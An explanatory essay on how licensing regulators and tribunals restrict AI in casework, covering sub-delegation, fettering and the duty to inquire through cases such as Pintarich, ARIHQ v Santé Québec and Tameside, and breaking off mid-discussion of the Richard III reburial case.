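# Rules on AI in regulatory decisions: why licensing and enforcement bodies limit what machines may do

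## How a licence is refused or removed, and what rules on AI forbid

In nursing, law, engineering and many other professions, a person needs a licence to practise. A public body called a professional regulator decides who gets a licence, disciplines members of the profession, and can take their licences away. In 2026 several regulators and tribunals published rules on how their own people may use artificial intelligence (AI) in casework. Some of these rules are only a few sentences long, and understanding what they forbid requires knowing how a case moves through such a body and who holds the power at each stage.

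That power comes from legislation. *A Practical Guide to Proceedings Before the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC)* (Lloyd, 2026) explains that the NMC, which regulates nurses, midwives and nursing associates in the United Kingdom, can act only where a 2001 order allows it to. The person or panel that a law empowers to decide is called the statutory decision-maker, and a single case usually has several of them in turn.

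All of these bodies have a duty to decide by a fair procedure, which lawyers call administrative fairness, procedural fairness or natural justice. Courts enforce it partly through judicial review, which checks whether a public body decided lawfully, not whether it decided well. Americans speak of due process. *Board of Nursing Complaint Process* (2013), from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), explains what that means for a nurse: she is told of the allegations, can answer them before an impartial body, may bring a lawyer at her own expense, and may appeal. The details vary by country and even between professions within one country. Lloyd quotes a High Court warning from 2020 that principles from one profession's scheme may be little help in understanding another's.

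### The tools, and an invented case

The Ministry for Regulation's *AI in Regulation*, a New Zealand government guide, explains the two types of AI that matter most here. Predictive AI learns patterns from existing data to classify, score or forecast. The Ministry's example is a system that flags high-risk licence applications using past compliance data. If past decisions were unfair, such a system will tend to repeat and amplify the unfairness. Generative AI, which includes ChatGPT and Copilot, produces new content such as summaries, letters and draft documents. It can also produce confident statements with no basis in fact, known as hallucinations.

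Suppose a hospital reports a nurse who gave a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug on a night shift. The patient recovers. The nurse admits the error but says the ward kept two strengths of the drug in nearly identical boxes, and a pharmacist's email in the 600 pages of evidence confirms this. The regulator, also hypothetical, has bought a tool that does three jobs. It scores the complaint for risk on arrival, giving this one 82 out of 100. It condenses the file to four pages, leaving out the email. After the hearing, it drafts the panel's reasons for its decision. Predictive AI produces the score, and generative AI produces the summary and the draft.

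Real regulators have reason to buy such a thing. Reports to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, rose by a third in a year, according to the SRA's *News from the Board*, and by the end of that year the monthly average was 80% above the previous year's. The SRA's board heard evidence that one cause may be people using AI to help with their complaints. Taddia (2026), in *SRA Eyes Legal AI Tools To Tackle Surge In Complaints*, reported that the SRA was exploring the legal AI products Legora and Harvey in response. So far, regulators seem to make only modest use of AI in casework. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the UK's health regulators, describes work on AI for case backlogs as early-stage. In one confirmed but narrow use, the Health and Care Professions Council, another UK regulator, bought software to redact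 case files, as its vendor announced in Simpson Associates' *The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) Chooses AI-Powered RedactXpert® SaaS* (2025).

### From application or complaint to court

Refusing a licence takes fewer steps than removing one. At the NMC, the Assistant Registrar considers the application, and the regulator must be satisfied about the applicant's training, health and character. A refused applicant receives a letter with the reasons and in some circumstances has 28 days to appeal to an independent panel, according to the NMC's *Registration appeals*. In Ontario, a committee considers applications that fall short of some requirement and may grant a licence, attach conditions or refuse, according to the College of Nurses of Ontario's *Registration Committee*. The applicant can then go to a separate review board, and after that to the Divisional Court.

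Statistics already influence such decisions without any AI. The NMC (2025) published a panel's reasons in the appeal of an applicant who had sat a computer-based test at a centre called Yunnik and later passed a fresh one. The Assistant Registrar accepted that the new pass proved proficiency, but reasoned that it did not explain how the applicant had finished the earlier test so quickly compared with candidates around the world. The NMC refused the application in May 2024 on grounds of character. The applicant denied fraud and appealed. A person made that decision, but it rested largely on a comparison with thousands of other candidates' test times, and the applicant had to answer it. A risk score would put people in the same position, probably with less chance of learning what the comparison was.

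A complaint against someone who already holds a licence is handled by more people. It first goes through triage, the sorting of complaints by urgency or seriousness. On the flowchart in the NMC's *Fitness to Practise process*, a triage team checks whether the NMC can look into a concern, and screening staff then decide whether it deserves a full investigation. In March 2025 the staff closed or moved on 806 cases at screening, and over the preceding year the NMC received an average of 546 new referrals a month (NMC, 2025). Many complaints end or go to another body early. According to *Notifications*, from Ahpra, the national agency that handles complaints about health practitioners in Australia, other complaints bodies kept or took over 27.7% of the cases Ahpra completed in one year.

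The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), which advises regulators, expects them to need triage tools that pick out duplicate and low-priority concerns "before a human ever sees them". If a complaint is closed because of a low score and nobody has read it, that is an automated decision, meaning one with no meaningful human involvement, even if the regulator classes the step as administrative.

The nurse with the score of 82 faces the opposite risk. Her high score could help to put her out of work long before any panel has found a fact against her. The NMC can ask for an interim order, which suspends or restricts a nurse during an investigation. The order can last 18 months, and the High Court can extend it by up to 12 months at a time. *Opportunities for Regulators in the Age of AI* (Vignoles, 2026) suggests that AI could help to identify cases that may need interim restrictions, but calls this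 one of the more controversial uses.

Investigators then gather the evidence and write a report, but they have no power over the licence. Vignoles, a regulatory lawyer at Kingsley Napley, sees most of the opportunities to use AI at this stage, where it could prepare chronologies and transcripts, sort documents for disclosure, search for missing information and check witness evidence for inconsistencies. She assumes throughout that people will scrutinise the output closely.

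The report then goes to case examiners, who decide whether there is a case to answer. They can close the matter, give advice or a warning, agree undertakings with the nurse, or send the case to a panel. In Ontario a committee does this job, and "screening" there refers to this later step. The committee reviews written materials (College of Nurses of Ontario, *Inquiries, Complaints and Reports Committee*), and neither the nurse nor the complainant attends (College of Nurses of Ontario, *Investigations*). A summary has more influence here than anywhere else in the process because the decision-makers see only documents. If they read the four-page summary instead of the 600 pages, and the nurse's submissions do not mention the pharmacist's email, they will not know about it.

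In the United States, boards discipline fewer than one percent of nursing licences a year, according to NCSBN's *Discipline*. Many contested cases there end in an agreement. NCSBN's *Board Proceedings* describes settlement conferences, used mostly where the evidence is strong, at which the board and the nurse agree on the terms. In the UK, cases that reach the final stage go to a panel of the Fitness to Practise Committee. The panel hears or reads the evidence, decides whether the nurse's fitness to practise is impaired, and may then impose conditions, suspend the nurse or strike her off. It deliberates in private, under a protection that lawyers call deliberative secrecy, and then gives written reasons.

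Who does what at this end of the process differs a good deal from place to place:

| Step in a nurse's case | United Kingdom | Ontario | North Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the case to a hearing | Case examiners | Screening committee panel | Board of nursing |
| Hears the evidence | Fitness to Practise Committee panel | Discipline Committee panel | Administrative law judge |
| Decides on the licence | The same panel | The same panel | Board members, after the judge's recommendation |
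| Hears an appeal | High Court, or Court of Session in Scotland | Superior Court of Justice | District court |

The North Dakota Board of Nursing's *Disciplinary Process* says that the judge writes findings of fact and a recommended order, which the board members review at their next meeting before taking the final action. So a decision-maker who used the drafting tool would not be the first to work from someone else's draft. But the judge, unlike a software vendor, has heard the witnesses and has a recognised place in the procedure.

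A UK nurse who loses a fitness to practise case has 28 days to appeal to a court, according to the NMC's *Appealing a fitness to practise outcome*. According to Lloyd, judges ask whether the panel got the law wrong, acted unfairly, reached an irrational conclusion, overlooked something relevant or imposed a wrong sanction, and they do not ordinarily weigh the evidence again. Judicial review covers decisions outside the statutory appeal, including some interim and procedural ones. The PSA also reviews every final decision and can take to court those it thinks too weak to protect the public. In a nurse's case, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2026) applied a standard of correctness to errors of law and a more forgiving one to errors of fact. She complained, among other things, that the committee had failed to refer to her evidence, but the court dismissed her case.

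Judges in such appeals rely heavily on the written reasons to learn what a panel took into account. If an AI tool drafted those reasons, they may cite evidence that no panel member considered or give a tidy argument that no member made, and the court would then be reviewing the tool's draft rather than the panel's reasoning.

Some removals involve no judgment. UK nurses must show at set intervals that they have kept up their practice and learning, a process called revalidation, and those who don't are automatically removed from the register. A rule that reserves decisions for people matters less in these cases, although someone still has to establish correctly whether the nurse met the requirements.

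### Three kinds of rule

A regulator that wants to limit AI in this process can forbid it to make decisions, keep confidential material out of AI tools unless someone has given permission, or require a person to approve whatever a tool produces. Policies often mix these rules, but each addresses a different danger, and a regulator can obey one while breaking another.

The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (March 2026) is an example of a rule that bars AI from making decisions. The Board is a tribunal for labour disputes and does not issue licences, but its members hear evidence and give reasons, as a disciplinary panel does. The statement calls members' decision-making "a human responsibility". Members do not use automated decision-making tools or generative AI "to render their decisions", and they are fully responsible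 for their reasoning, conclusions and findings.

The statement does not mention research, summaries or editing. On a narrow reading, a member may ask a chatbot for precedents, have a long record condensed, or run a finished draft through a style checker, since none of these makes a decision. But the Board also describes each decision as the members' own analysis and evaluation of the evidentiary record, and a member who had read only a summary could hardly claim that. The stricter reading therefore seems better for summaries, but it does not rule out grammar checks and leaves research in doubt. The statement also does not cover staff who handle a case before it reaches a member, so a similar rule at the nurse's regulator would not apply to the risk score.

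Other Canadian tribunals answer some of these questions, but their answers differ. The Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board's *Practice Direction* uses almost the same wording about human responsibility. The Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada's *Policy on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) bars members from using AI to make their decisions but lets them use it to correct grammar and style. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada is stricter. Its internal policies prohibit the use of AI in preparing cases as well as in deciding them, according to its *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI in IRB proceedings*. The four-page summary of the nurse's file would break that rule. In Australia, Professional Services Review's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* goes further and rules out any decision influenced by AI.

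Rules on confidential material restrict what people may enter into an AI tool, regardless of its output. Much of the worry is about public tools, which are open to anyone and where the regulator has no contract protecting its data. Kingsley Napley (2026) advises that panel members must not enter anything into a public chatbot that is not already in the public domain. The Ethical Standards Commissioner's *AI Policy* (2026), from a Scottish office that handles complaints about the conduct of people in public life, covers approved tools too. Staff may use only generative tools that the office has approved, and they may not enter personal data or sensitive information into them, including internal deliberations on how to handle a complaint. They also may not phrase a question in a way that hints at the Commissioner's view, for instance by asking a tool to confirm that swearing in a council chamber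 breaches the councillors' code. The policy explains generative AI poorly, as working like a giant database, but the concern about losing control of what one types does not depend on that explanation.

Other rules are conditional. The *Artificial intelligence security policy* of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and is not a regulator, requires staff to get approval before they use certain kinds of information with an AI tool.

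Approval here means permission, given beforehand, to use a tool or to put certain material into it. In rules about output, it means that a person has read what the tool produced and signs it off. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* of South Australia's energy and water ombudsman (EWOSA) includes both. The ombudsman's office assesses tools and their intended uses before approving them, and staff must review and approve any substantive letter that AI has drafted before it goes out.

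Permission to use a tool and sign-off on a document require different knowledge and usually come from different people. A manager or security officer giving permission checks the contract, where the data goes and whether the tool suits the task, and perhaps does this once for thousands of later uses. The person signing off a document needs to know the case. The manager who approved the tool used by the nurse's regulator had never heard of the nurse and could not have noticed that an email was missing from the summary. Someone who checks the summary against the file might notice, but cannot undo the disclosure if the file should never have gone into the tool.

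The nurse's case shows how someone can break one rule without breaking the others. If the panel chair pastes the members' notes into a public chatbot to polish the prose and then checks every word, no machine has made a decision and a person has signed off the result, but the chair has sent confidential deliberations outside the regulator. If the approved tool closes low-scoring complaints on the regulator's own computers, the data stays safe, but a machine has decided those complaints. If a case officer sends the nurse an AI-drafted letter without reading it, the officer breaks the sign-off rule even if the letter is accurate.

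The phrase "human approval" also does not specify which human. A case officer may carefully read, correct and approve the tool's draft reasons, and the panel may then issue them unread. A person has approved the draft, but the law gave the decision to the panel, and neither the case officer nor the software can exercise that power. Lawyers call this problem sub-delegation, which means passing a legal power to someone or something the law did not name.

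## Who is allowed to decide

The legal case against letting an AI system decide who may practise a profession does not depend on how well the system decides. It runs like this:

1. Legislation gives the power to grant, refuse or remove a licence to a particular person or body.
2. That person or body must use the power itself, unless the law lets it pass the power on.
3. An AI system is not the person or body that the law names, and the law has not let the power pass to it.
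4. So if an AI system makes the decision, the decision is unlawful.

Better software doesn't weaken this argument, because even a tool that judged nurses more fairly than any panel would not be the body allowed to decide. But the argument's steps have exceptions, and these cover a good deal of AI use.

Legislation names who may decide, which is obvious at the end of a case, when only the panel can strike off the nurse who gave the wrong dose. It is less obvious at the start. An employee who sorts new complaints by urgency may be following an office routine rather than using a statutory power, and if so, using a tool to sort them doesn't transfer any legal power. But closing a complaint ends the case, and the law usually specifies who may do that. A regulator could probably use a risk score to order its queue, but it could still be acting unlawfully if it used the same score to close complaints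 that nobody had read.

### Passing the power on

English courts applied the rule against sub-delegation to workplace discipline in two cases about dockworkers. After the Second World War, legislation gave a local board in each port the power to discipline registered dockers. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the London board had left suspensions to its port manager, who suspended men in a dispute over unloading sugar. The Court of Appeal held that the board could not delegate that power to him and that the suspensions had no legal effect. The board could not make them valid by approving them afterwards. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that later approval could have no more effect than a prior instruction, which would have been worthless.

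That point matters for any rule under which a person approves a tool's output. If the tool has in substance chosen the penalty, the panel only ratifies that choice by signing. On Denning's reasoning, ratification is not enough, and the panel must decide the case itself, even if it had help.

In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), the power stayed much closer to its original holder. A local board sent the case of a docker who had failed to report for a job to its own disciplinary committee, which dismissed him, removing him from the register and so from his trade. The House of Lords held the dismissal void but did not rule out all delegation of disciplinary powers. Lord Somervell considered the nature of the duty and the character of whoever held it. This duty included decisions that could deprive a man of his livelihood, and the law had given it to a board on which employers and workers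 were equally represented. A professional register works in much the same way, so *Vine* is about as close as the older cases come to the nurse's situation.

Many statutes let a body delegate its power to, for example, a committee or a named officer. If the dock scheme had contained such a clause, Vine would probably have lost. The main exception that applies without such a clause comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war a government department requisitioned a food factory, and a civil servant signed the letter. The company objected that the people given the power by law had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally. An official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it, including for leaving the matter to someone too junior.

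Part of that reasoning fits software fairly well. The volume of work is just as great, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer system as much as for a clerk. But Lord Greene was describing responsible officials whom a minister could be blamed for choosing badly. In the conference paper *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2024) warns that nobody can assume *Carltona* covers automated systems. He adds that a statutory power to delegate to a human may not cover a machine either. The question hardly arises for professional regulators, because a disciplinary panel is not a minister and has no department. A regulator that wants to automate a decision must find the authority in its own legislation.

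### Keeping the power without using it

A decision-maker who keeps the power to decide can also break the law by no longer exercising judgment. Lawyers call this fettering discretion, and the leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could give grants towards new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and was refused a grant. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a public body may adopt a policy, even one so precise that it looks like a rule, provided it will still listen to anyone with something new to say.

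On this basis, the nurse's regulator could have a policy of considering an interim order whenever a complaint scores above 80. It would act lawfully if the staff who apply the policy listen when she tells them about the nearly identical boxes, but not if no explanation could ever change their decision. If staff had followed the score in several hundred cases without exception, that would not prove they were closed to explanations, but a court would want to know why they had never departed from it.

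An official who follows someone else's view too closely has the same effect as one who follows a rule too closely. In a 1970 case that Sales cites, *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing*, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. Officials may take advice, as long as the adviser does not dictate the result.

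Two old cases about cinema licences may be the closest parallel to a regulator's use of software bought from a vendor. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it show only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court struck the condition down because the council had given its own power to an outside body. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, the court accepted a similar condition because the council had kept the right to make exceptions. A vendor whose software score settles cases is in the same position as the film censors, and the regulator's best defence is that it, like the London council, has kept the right to make exceptions.

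Sales thinks the rule on fettering may limit AI to assisting where the law gives the decision-maker discretion, for instance by raising red flags for a person to examine. He doubts that AI is suited to deciding whether someone is "of good character", a question the NMC faces with every applicant. Some of his reasons have become out of date since 2024. He describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria uniformly, which fits a risk score better than a language model that can read a nurse's explanation and respond to it. The legal rule still applies, because it concerns whether the human decision-maker kept an open mind. Sales also notes that courts increasingly value policies that officials apply predictably, with exceptions for unusual cases, and thinks automated systems could help with that.

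### Does a decision need a mind behind it?

All of this assumes that a court can tell who made a decision, or whether anyone did. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that the tax office sent without anyone there reading it. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The officer on the case, Mr Celantano, had the legal authority to waive it but believed he did not. He spoke to Pintarich and the accountant, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters.

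In the letter, sent under a Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, described as including interest, if he paid it by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on that day. In 2016 the office decided to waive only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already decided in his favour and could not decide again.

All three appeal judges read the letter as the taxpayer did, as a promise that the payment would settle everything, but two of them still ruled against him. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The tax office had sent a letter, but no one there had reached the conclusion it expressed, and Celantano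 had meant to deal with the interest later.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves human thought but believed this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would take it for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, got back the wrong text and signed it unread, the letter would still have bound the office, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He thought an agency could otherwise disown any letter by saying that its contents differed from what its officer had in mind. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted that, given how closely people now work with automated systems.

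The majority's view strongly supports the claim that a machine cannot decide alone, but it protected the official. In licensing, it could leave an applicant with an automatic letter saying a licence has been granted when nobody has granted it. An applicant refused automatically might have no decision to appeal against, and would have to ask a court to make the regulator consider the application. Kerr's approach seems better for people who have to rely on official letters. It also separates whether a decision was made from whether it was lawful, which the majority's test treats as one question. An automatic refusal can then be a real decision, open to appeal, and still be unlawful. Neither opinion settles the matter for AI, because Celantano's template was not an AI system and the tax office had never set it up to decide anything.

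### An award with invented authorities

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award over AI-generated reasoning in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, by the international law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as the first publicly reported case of its kind. Centre de santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, had claimed about $1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority for a period from 2019 to 2022 when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, a written notice of disagreement was due within 90 days. ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, sent one in August 2024.

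The dispute went to an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late. ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul his award, arguing that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy and that Jeanniot had handed part of his decision-making power to a generative AI tool.

Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the public policy argument. A Quebec court may not annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and Sheehan was not persuaded that the arbitrator had. A real Court of Appeal ruling had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

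Instead of that ruling, Jeanniot had cited an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand that nobody could find. He had also cited three non-existent court decisions, whose reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that Quebec's legal information service confirmed was fictitious. A real decision with a similar reference number involved a 30-day limit, but that limit came from the Labour Code, and Jeanniot had cited his authority as being about a contractual limit. Outside his summaries of the parties' positions, Jeanniot's own award relied on no other legal authorities.

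The health authority argued that AI use was not a ground for annulment and that the court should not find AI use without expert evidence. Sheehan accepted the first point but noted that failure to follow the agreed procedure is a ground. He rejected the second because AI use had to be proved only on the balance of probabilities, and anyone could look up the reference numbers. The authority also relied on Federal Court rulings that had rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan distinguished those rulings because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made the decision. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

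Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator must write the decision personally. The parties chose this arbitrator and are entitled to his judgment. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, and the public has to be able to trust the process. Sheehan also quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that decision-makers often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. On this view, a decision-maker who outsources the writing of the reasons has given up part of the deciding, even after reaching a conclusion.

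Sheehan still allowed decision-makers to use research assistants, clerks, translation and help with citations, and to consult colleagues, as long as the decision-maker remained responsible for the drafting and no third party took control of the reasons. He cited *Khan v College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario* (1992) for that condition. In that case, a professional regulator's disciplinary committee had a lawyer's help with its reasons. Sheehan also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

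Jeanniot gave a rather different account to the journal *Global Arbitration Review*, and Mayer Brown repeats it. He said he had drafted the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and only then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked the authorities. The judgment does not include this explanation, and Sheehan worked from the award itself.

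If the account is true, "delegation" is an awkward word for what happened, because Jeanniot had already made up his mind when he added the false citations. In that case he was careless, but he still made the decision himself. The invented references show that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence of who reached the conclusion. Sheehan's ruling is easier to defend on the other fault he found, the failure to review. The false authorities were central to the reasoning, and Sheehan thought a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered had he looked them up. Jeanniot might well have done so, though the genuine Court of Appeal ruling would have supported the same result.

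Sheehan said that not every award with wrong references or AI drafting should be set aside. A court should weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Minimal use of AI, or use on a minor issue, might not be enough to set an award aside.

### What carries over to a regulator

*ARIHQ* was a private arbitration, so the arbitrator's power came from an agreement. Much of the reasoning rests on the parties' freedom to choose their judge, which a nurse before a disciplinary panel does not have. The ban on delegation still applies to such panels, because Sheehan took it partly from public law. He quoted the Supreme Court of Canada's statement that a body with a statutory power must exercise it itself unless the statute expressly or impliedly allows otherwise. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary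 by a writer generally enthusiastic about AI in public administration, calls the case "a basic sub-delegation issue". It also suggests that signs of AI use might justify lifting the secrecy of deliberations.

Parties to a contract can agree to have an AI draft the decision in their dispute, but a nurse and her regulator cannot agree to replace the panel that the statute names. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) gives the example of the American Arbitration Association, which since November 2025 has offered an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The tool drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises it.

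The consequences may also differ. Sheehan had no power to ask whether the award was correct, so a serious flaw in the process was enough to set it aside. A court hearing an appeal or a judicial review can look at more than the process, and he left open whether it might uphold a sound decision despite the same breach. That possibility is hard to reconcile with *Barnard* and *Vine*, where the judges treated penalties from the wrong body as void without asking whether the men deserved them. The most likely way to reconcile them is to distinguish a panel that decided but checked its sources badly from one that never decided at all. It makes sense to ask whether the decision was right anyway only in the first case.

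Two South African rulings from later in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which kind of case a court is dealing with. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned divorced parents who disagreed about which school their children should attend. An acting judge had ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father appealed. Lawyers for both sides accepted that his judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, quotations stitched together from different cases and one case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". The mother's lawyer had not supplied any of the incorrect references.

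Two of the three appeal judges found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Opperman agreed with the order but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not been heard and a professional body should look into it. She distinguished between AI as an assistant and AI as a decision-maker. An assistant may summarise, research, edit and support drafting if a judge verifies the output. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to have a court or other independent tribunal decide a legal dispute. Instead, she considered the application afresh under existing law.

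Milo, a South African lawyer, calls this the leading judicial discussion in the common law world of the risks of delegating decisions to AI. That is generous, since it consists of one judge's remarks about facts she did not establish. Her distinction is useful, but it doesn't help readers tell from a faulty judgment which role the AI played.

Opperman also quoted a much stricter approach from India's Supreme Court, which declared in July 2026 that a ruling based on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material had no direct bearing on the result. Such a rule is easy to apply, and courts don't have to guess whether the fake precedents influenced the judge. But in *FJL* it would have invalidated an order that three appeal judges thought right, with the children's schooling at stake.

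The second South African case is closer to regulation because it involved a statutory body. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reported on a ruling about Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at the country's public body for resolving labour disputes. Six former Post Office employees claimed unfair dismissal. The Post Office was in business rescue, a process that shields a struggling company from legal proceedings. Fakude let the claim go ahead and cited a judgment that he called decisive, but the citation belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas.

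Acting Judge Sean Snyman of the Labour Court said that Fakude appeared to have relied on AI and had plainly never checked the result. He said an arbitrator who uses AI for research must verify that a judgment exists and then read it. He stopped the arbitration and called Fakude's ruling a "nullity". As Broughton reports it, the ruling was a nullity because the law bars proceedings against a company in rescue. It would therefore have been open to challenge even with accurate citations, and Snyman did not find that using AI automatically voids a ruling. Snyman also said the court in *FJL* had found that an acting judge used AI hallucinations, but Opperman had not been willing to go that far.

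### Is a tool a delegate at all?

Supporters of automation can object that using software is not delegation, because delegation passes power from one person to another and software is not a person. On this view an AI tool is an instrument, like a calculator, and its output is the act of the body that uses it. Sales describes one version of this view, in which an authority that adopts an automated system has settled an indefinite number of future cases in advance, so that "the will of the computer is the will of the authority".

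The objection succeeds for fixed rules. If a nurse must pay a fee by a certain date, a program that checks the date takes no judgment away from anyone. The objection is much weaker where the law calls for judgment. If the regulator decided the nurse's case on the day it installed the tool, it decided before she had made her error and without hearing about the pharmacist's email. Calling the tool an instrument then avoids the charge of sub-delegation but invites the charge of fettering, and this is about as clear a case of fettering as one could find. The regulator also can't easily claim to have chosen a rule that a model learned from data and that its own staff could not state. If anyone chose the rule, it was probably the vendor, which raises the same sub-delegation problem as the film censors.

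A better test comes from a case involving a human assistant. In 1999 Milo, assistant to the arbitrator Peter Reynolds, wrote the first draft of an award from Reynolds' views and directions. Reynolds then restructured and edited it. The losing party saw this on the bill and complained that Reynolds had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the parties had agreed to his having an assistant. The court held that the deciding question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". That test does not depend on whether the helper is a person, a program, a delegate or an instrument.

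It sorts the nurse's case fairly well. If the panel reaches its conclusions, tells the drafting tool what they are and why, and then reworks the text, it has done what Reynolds did. If the tool writes the reasons first and the panel adopts them, the panel looks more like a Home Secretary whom Sales mentions, who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. The case is harder when the panel has a provisional view and asks the tool for reasons to support it. A human clerk who could not make the argument work might say so, but a language model will usually produce a fluent argument for the conclusion it was given, and the panel would lose the chance to discover through writing that its first impression was wrong. Sales would require real oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces, makes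 such oversight hard to achieve even when a policy requires it.

### When a statute lets a computer decide

Legislatures can remove the problem by authorising computers to make decisions. In *Pintarich*, Justice Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as a law that treats decisions made by computer programs as those of a government agency. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make welfare benefit decisions that would otherwise fall to the minister, provided an officer is responsible for operating it. Where such a law applies, the argument that the power cannot pass to a machine fails. A legislature can also require a human to decide. In France, according to Mayer Brown, only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator.

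These provisions are also some evidence that *Carltona* does not plainly cover computers where a statute doesn't mention them, because Parliament would otherwise have had little need to mention computers in 1998. This isn't conclusive, since legislatures often write down what the law already is to avoid arguments. But it supports Lord Sales's caution, and a regulator whose statute mentions only a registrar, a committee or a panel would take a considerable risk by letting software refuse a licence.

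A regulator's own AI policy cannot give a tool the power to decide if the statute withholds that power. When the Canada Industrial Relations Board reserves decisions to its members, it is largely restating what the law would require anyway.

Checking whether a business name is free to register is also easy to automate, because it mostly involves comparing the name with others. Deciding whether a nurse who admits a serious error is safe to practise can't be done by comparison, though a legislature could still give that decision to a program. The nurse could then no longer argue that the wrong body had decided her case, but she could still complain that the decision failed to take account of the pharmacist's email.

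## What an official must know about a tool before relying on it

English law requires officials to take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision needs, which is known as the duty to inquire. An official who decides on too little information can act unlawfully even if they made the decision themselves and listened to everyone who had something to say. The duty matters particularly when a person decides after seeing an AI-generated score, summary or draft, because the special safeguards in UK data protection law cover only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

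### A minister and 240 school places

The duty comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976), a dispute about grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Tameside's Labour council had planned to abolish its five grammar schools in September 1976, and the education secretary had approved the plan. In May the Conservatives won control of the council after promising to keep the schools. They proposed to use school reports, records and interviews to fill 240 grammar school places from a year group of about 3,000. The education secretary thought it was too late to change course. A 1944 Act let him overrule a council that was acting unreasonably, and on 11 June he ordered Tameside to carry out the old plan.

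The minister's department argued that the council had already made 653 of the 802 staff changes the old plan needed, signed building contracts and prepared courses. Lord Wilberforce said these points had been "completely exploded" in the lower courts. The remaining issue was whether the council could select pupils properly in the time left. The minister doubted it could, and three teaching unions had threatened not to cooperate, but the judges ruled against him.

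Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably by pressing on despite the unions' threat, and imperfect selection would not have been enough to show that. To answer the question, the minister needed some idea of how many head teachers would still refuse to help once he had declined to step in, and Lord Diplock found no sign that he had thought about it.

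Diplock decided the case on the first question, but later courts built the duty to inquire on the second. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because someone who asks the wrong question usually collects the wrong information. An official makes a similar mistake by asking only whether a tool is accurate in general, when the question is whether this applicant is fit to practise.

### The limits of the duty

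The duty is weaker than it sounds. After archaeologists found Richard III's skeleton under a Leicester car park, a group representing descendants of his family objected to his reburial in Leicester Cathedral without wide consultation, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014) recounts. The High Court ruled against them in *R (Plantagenet Alliance Ltd) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014).

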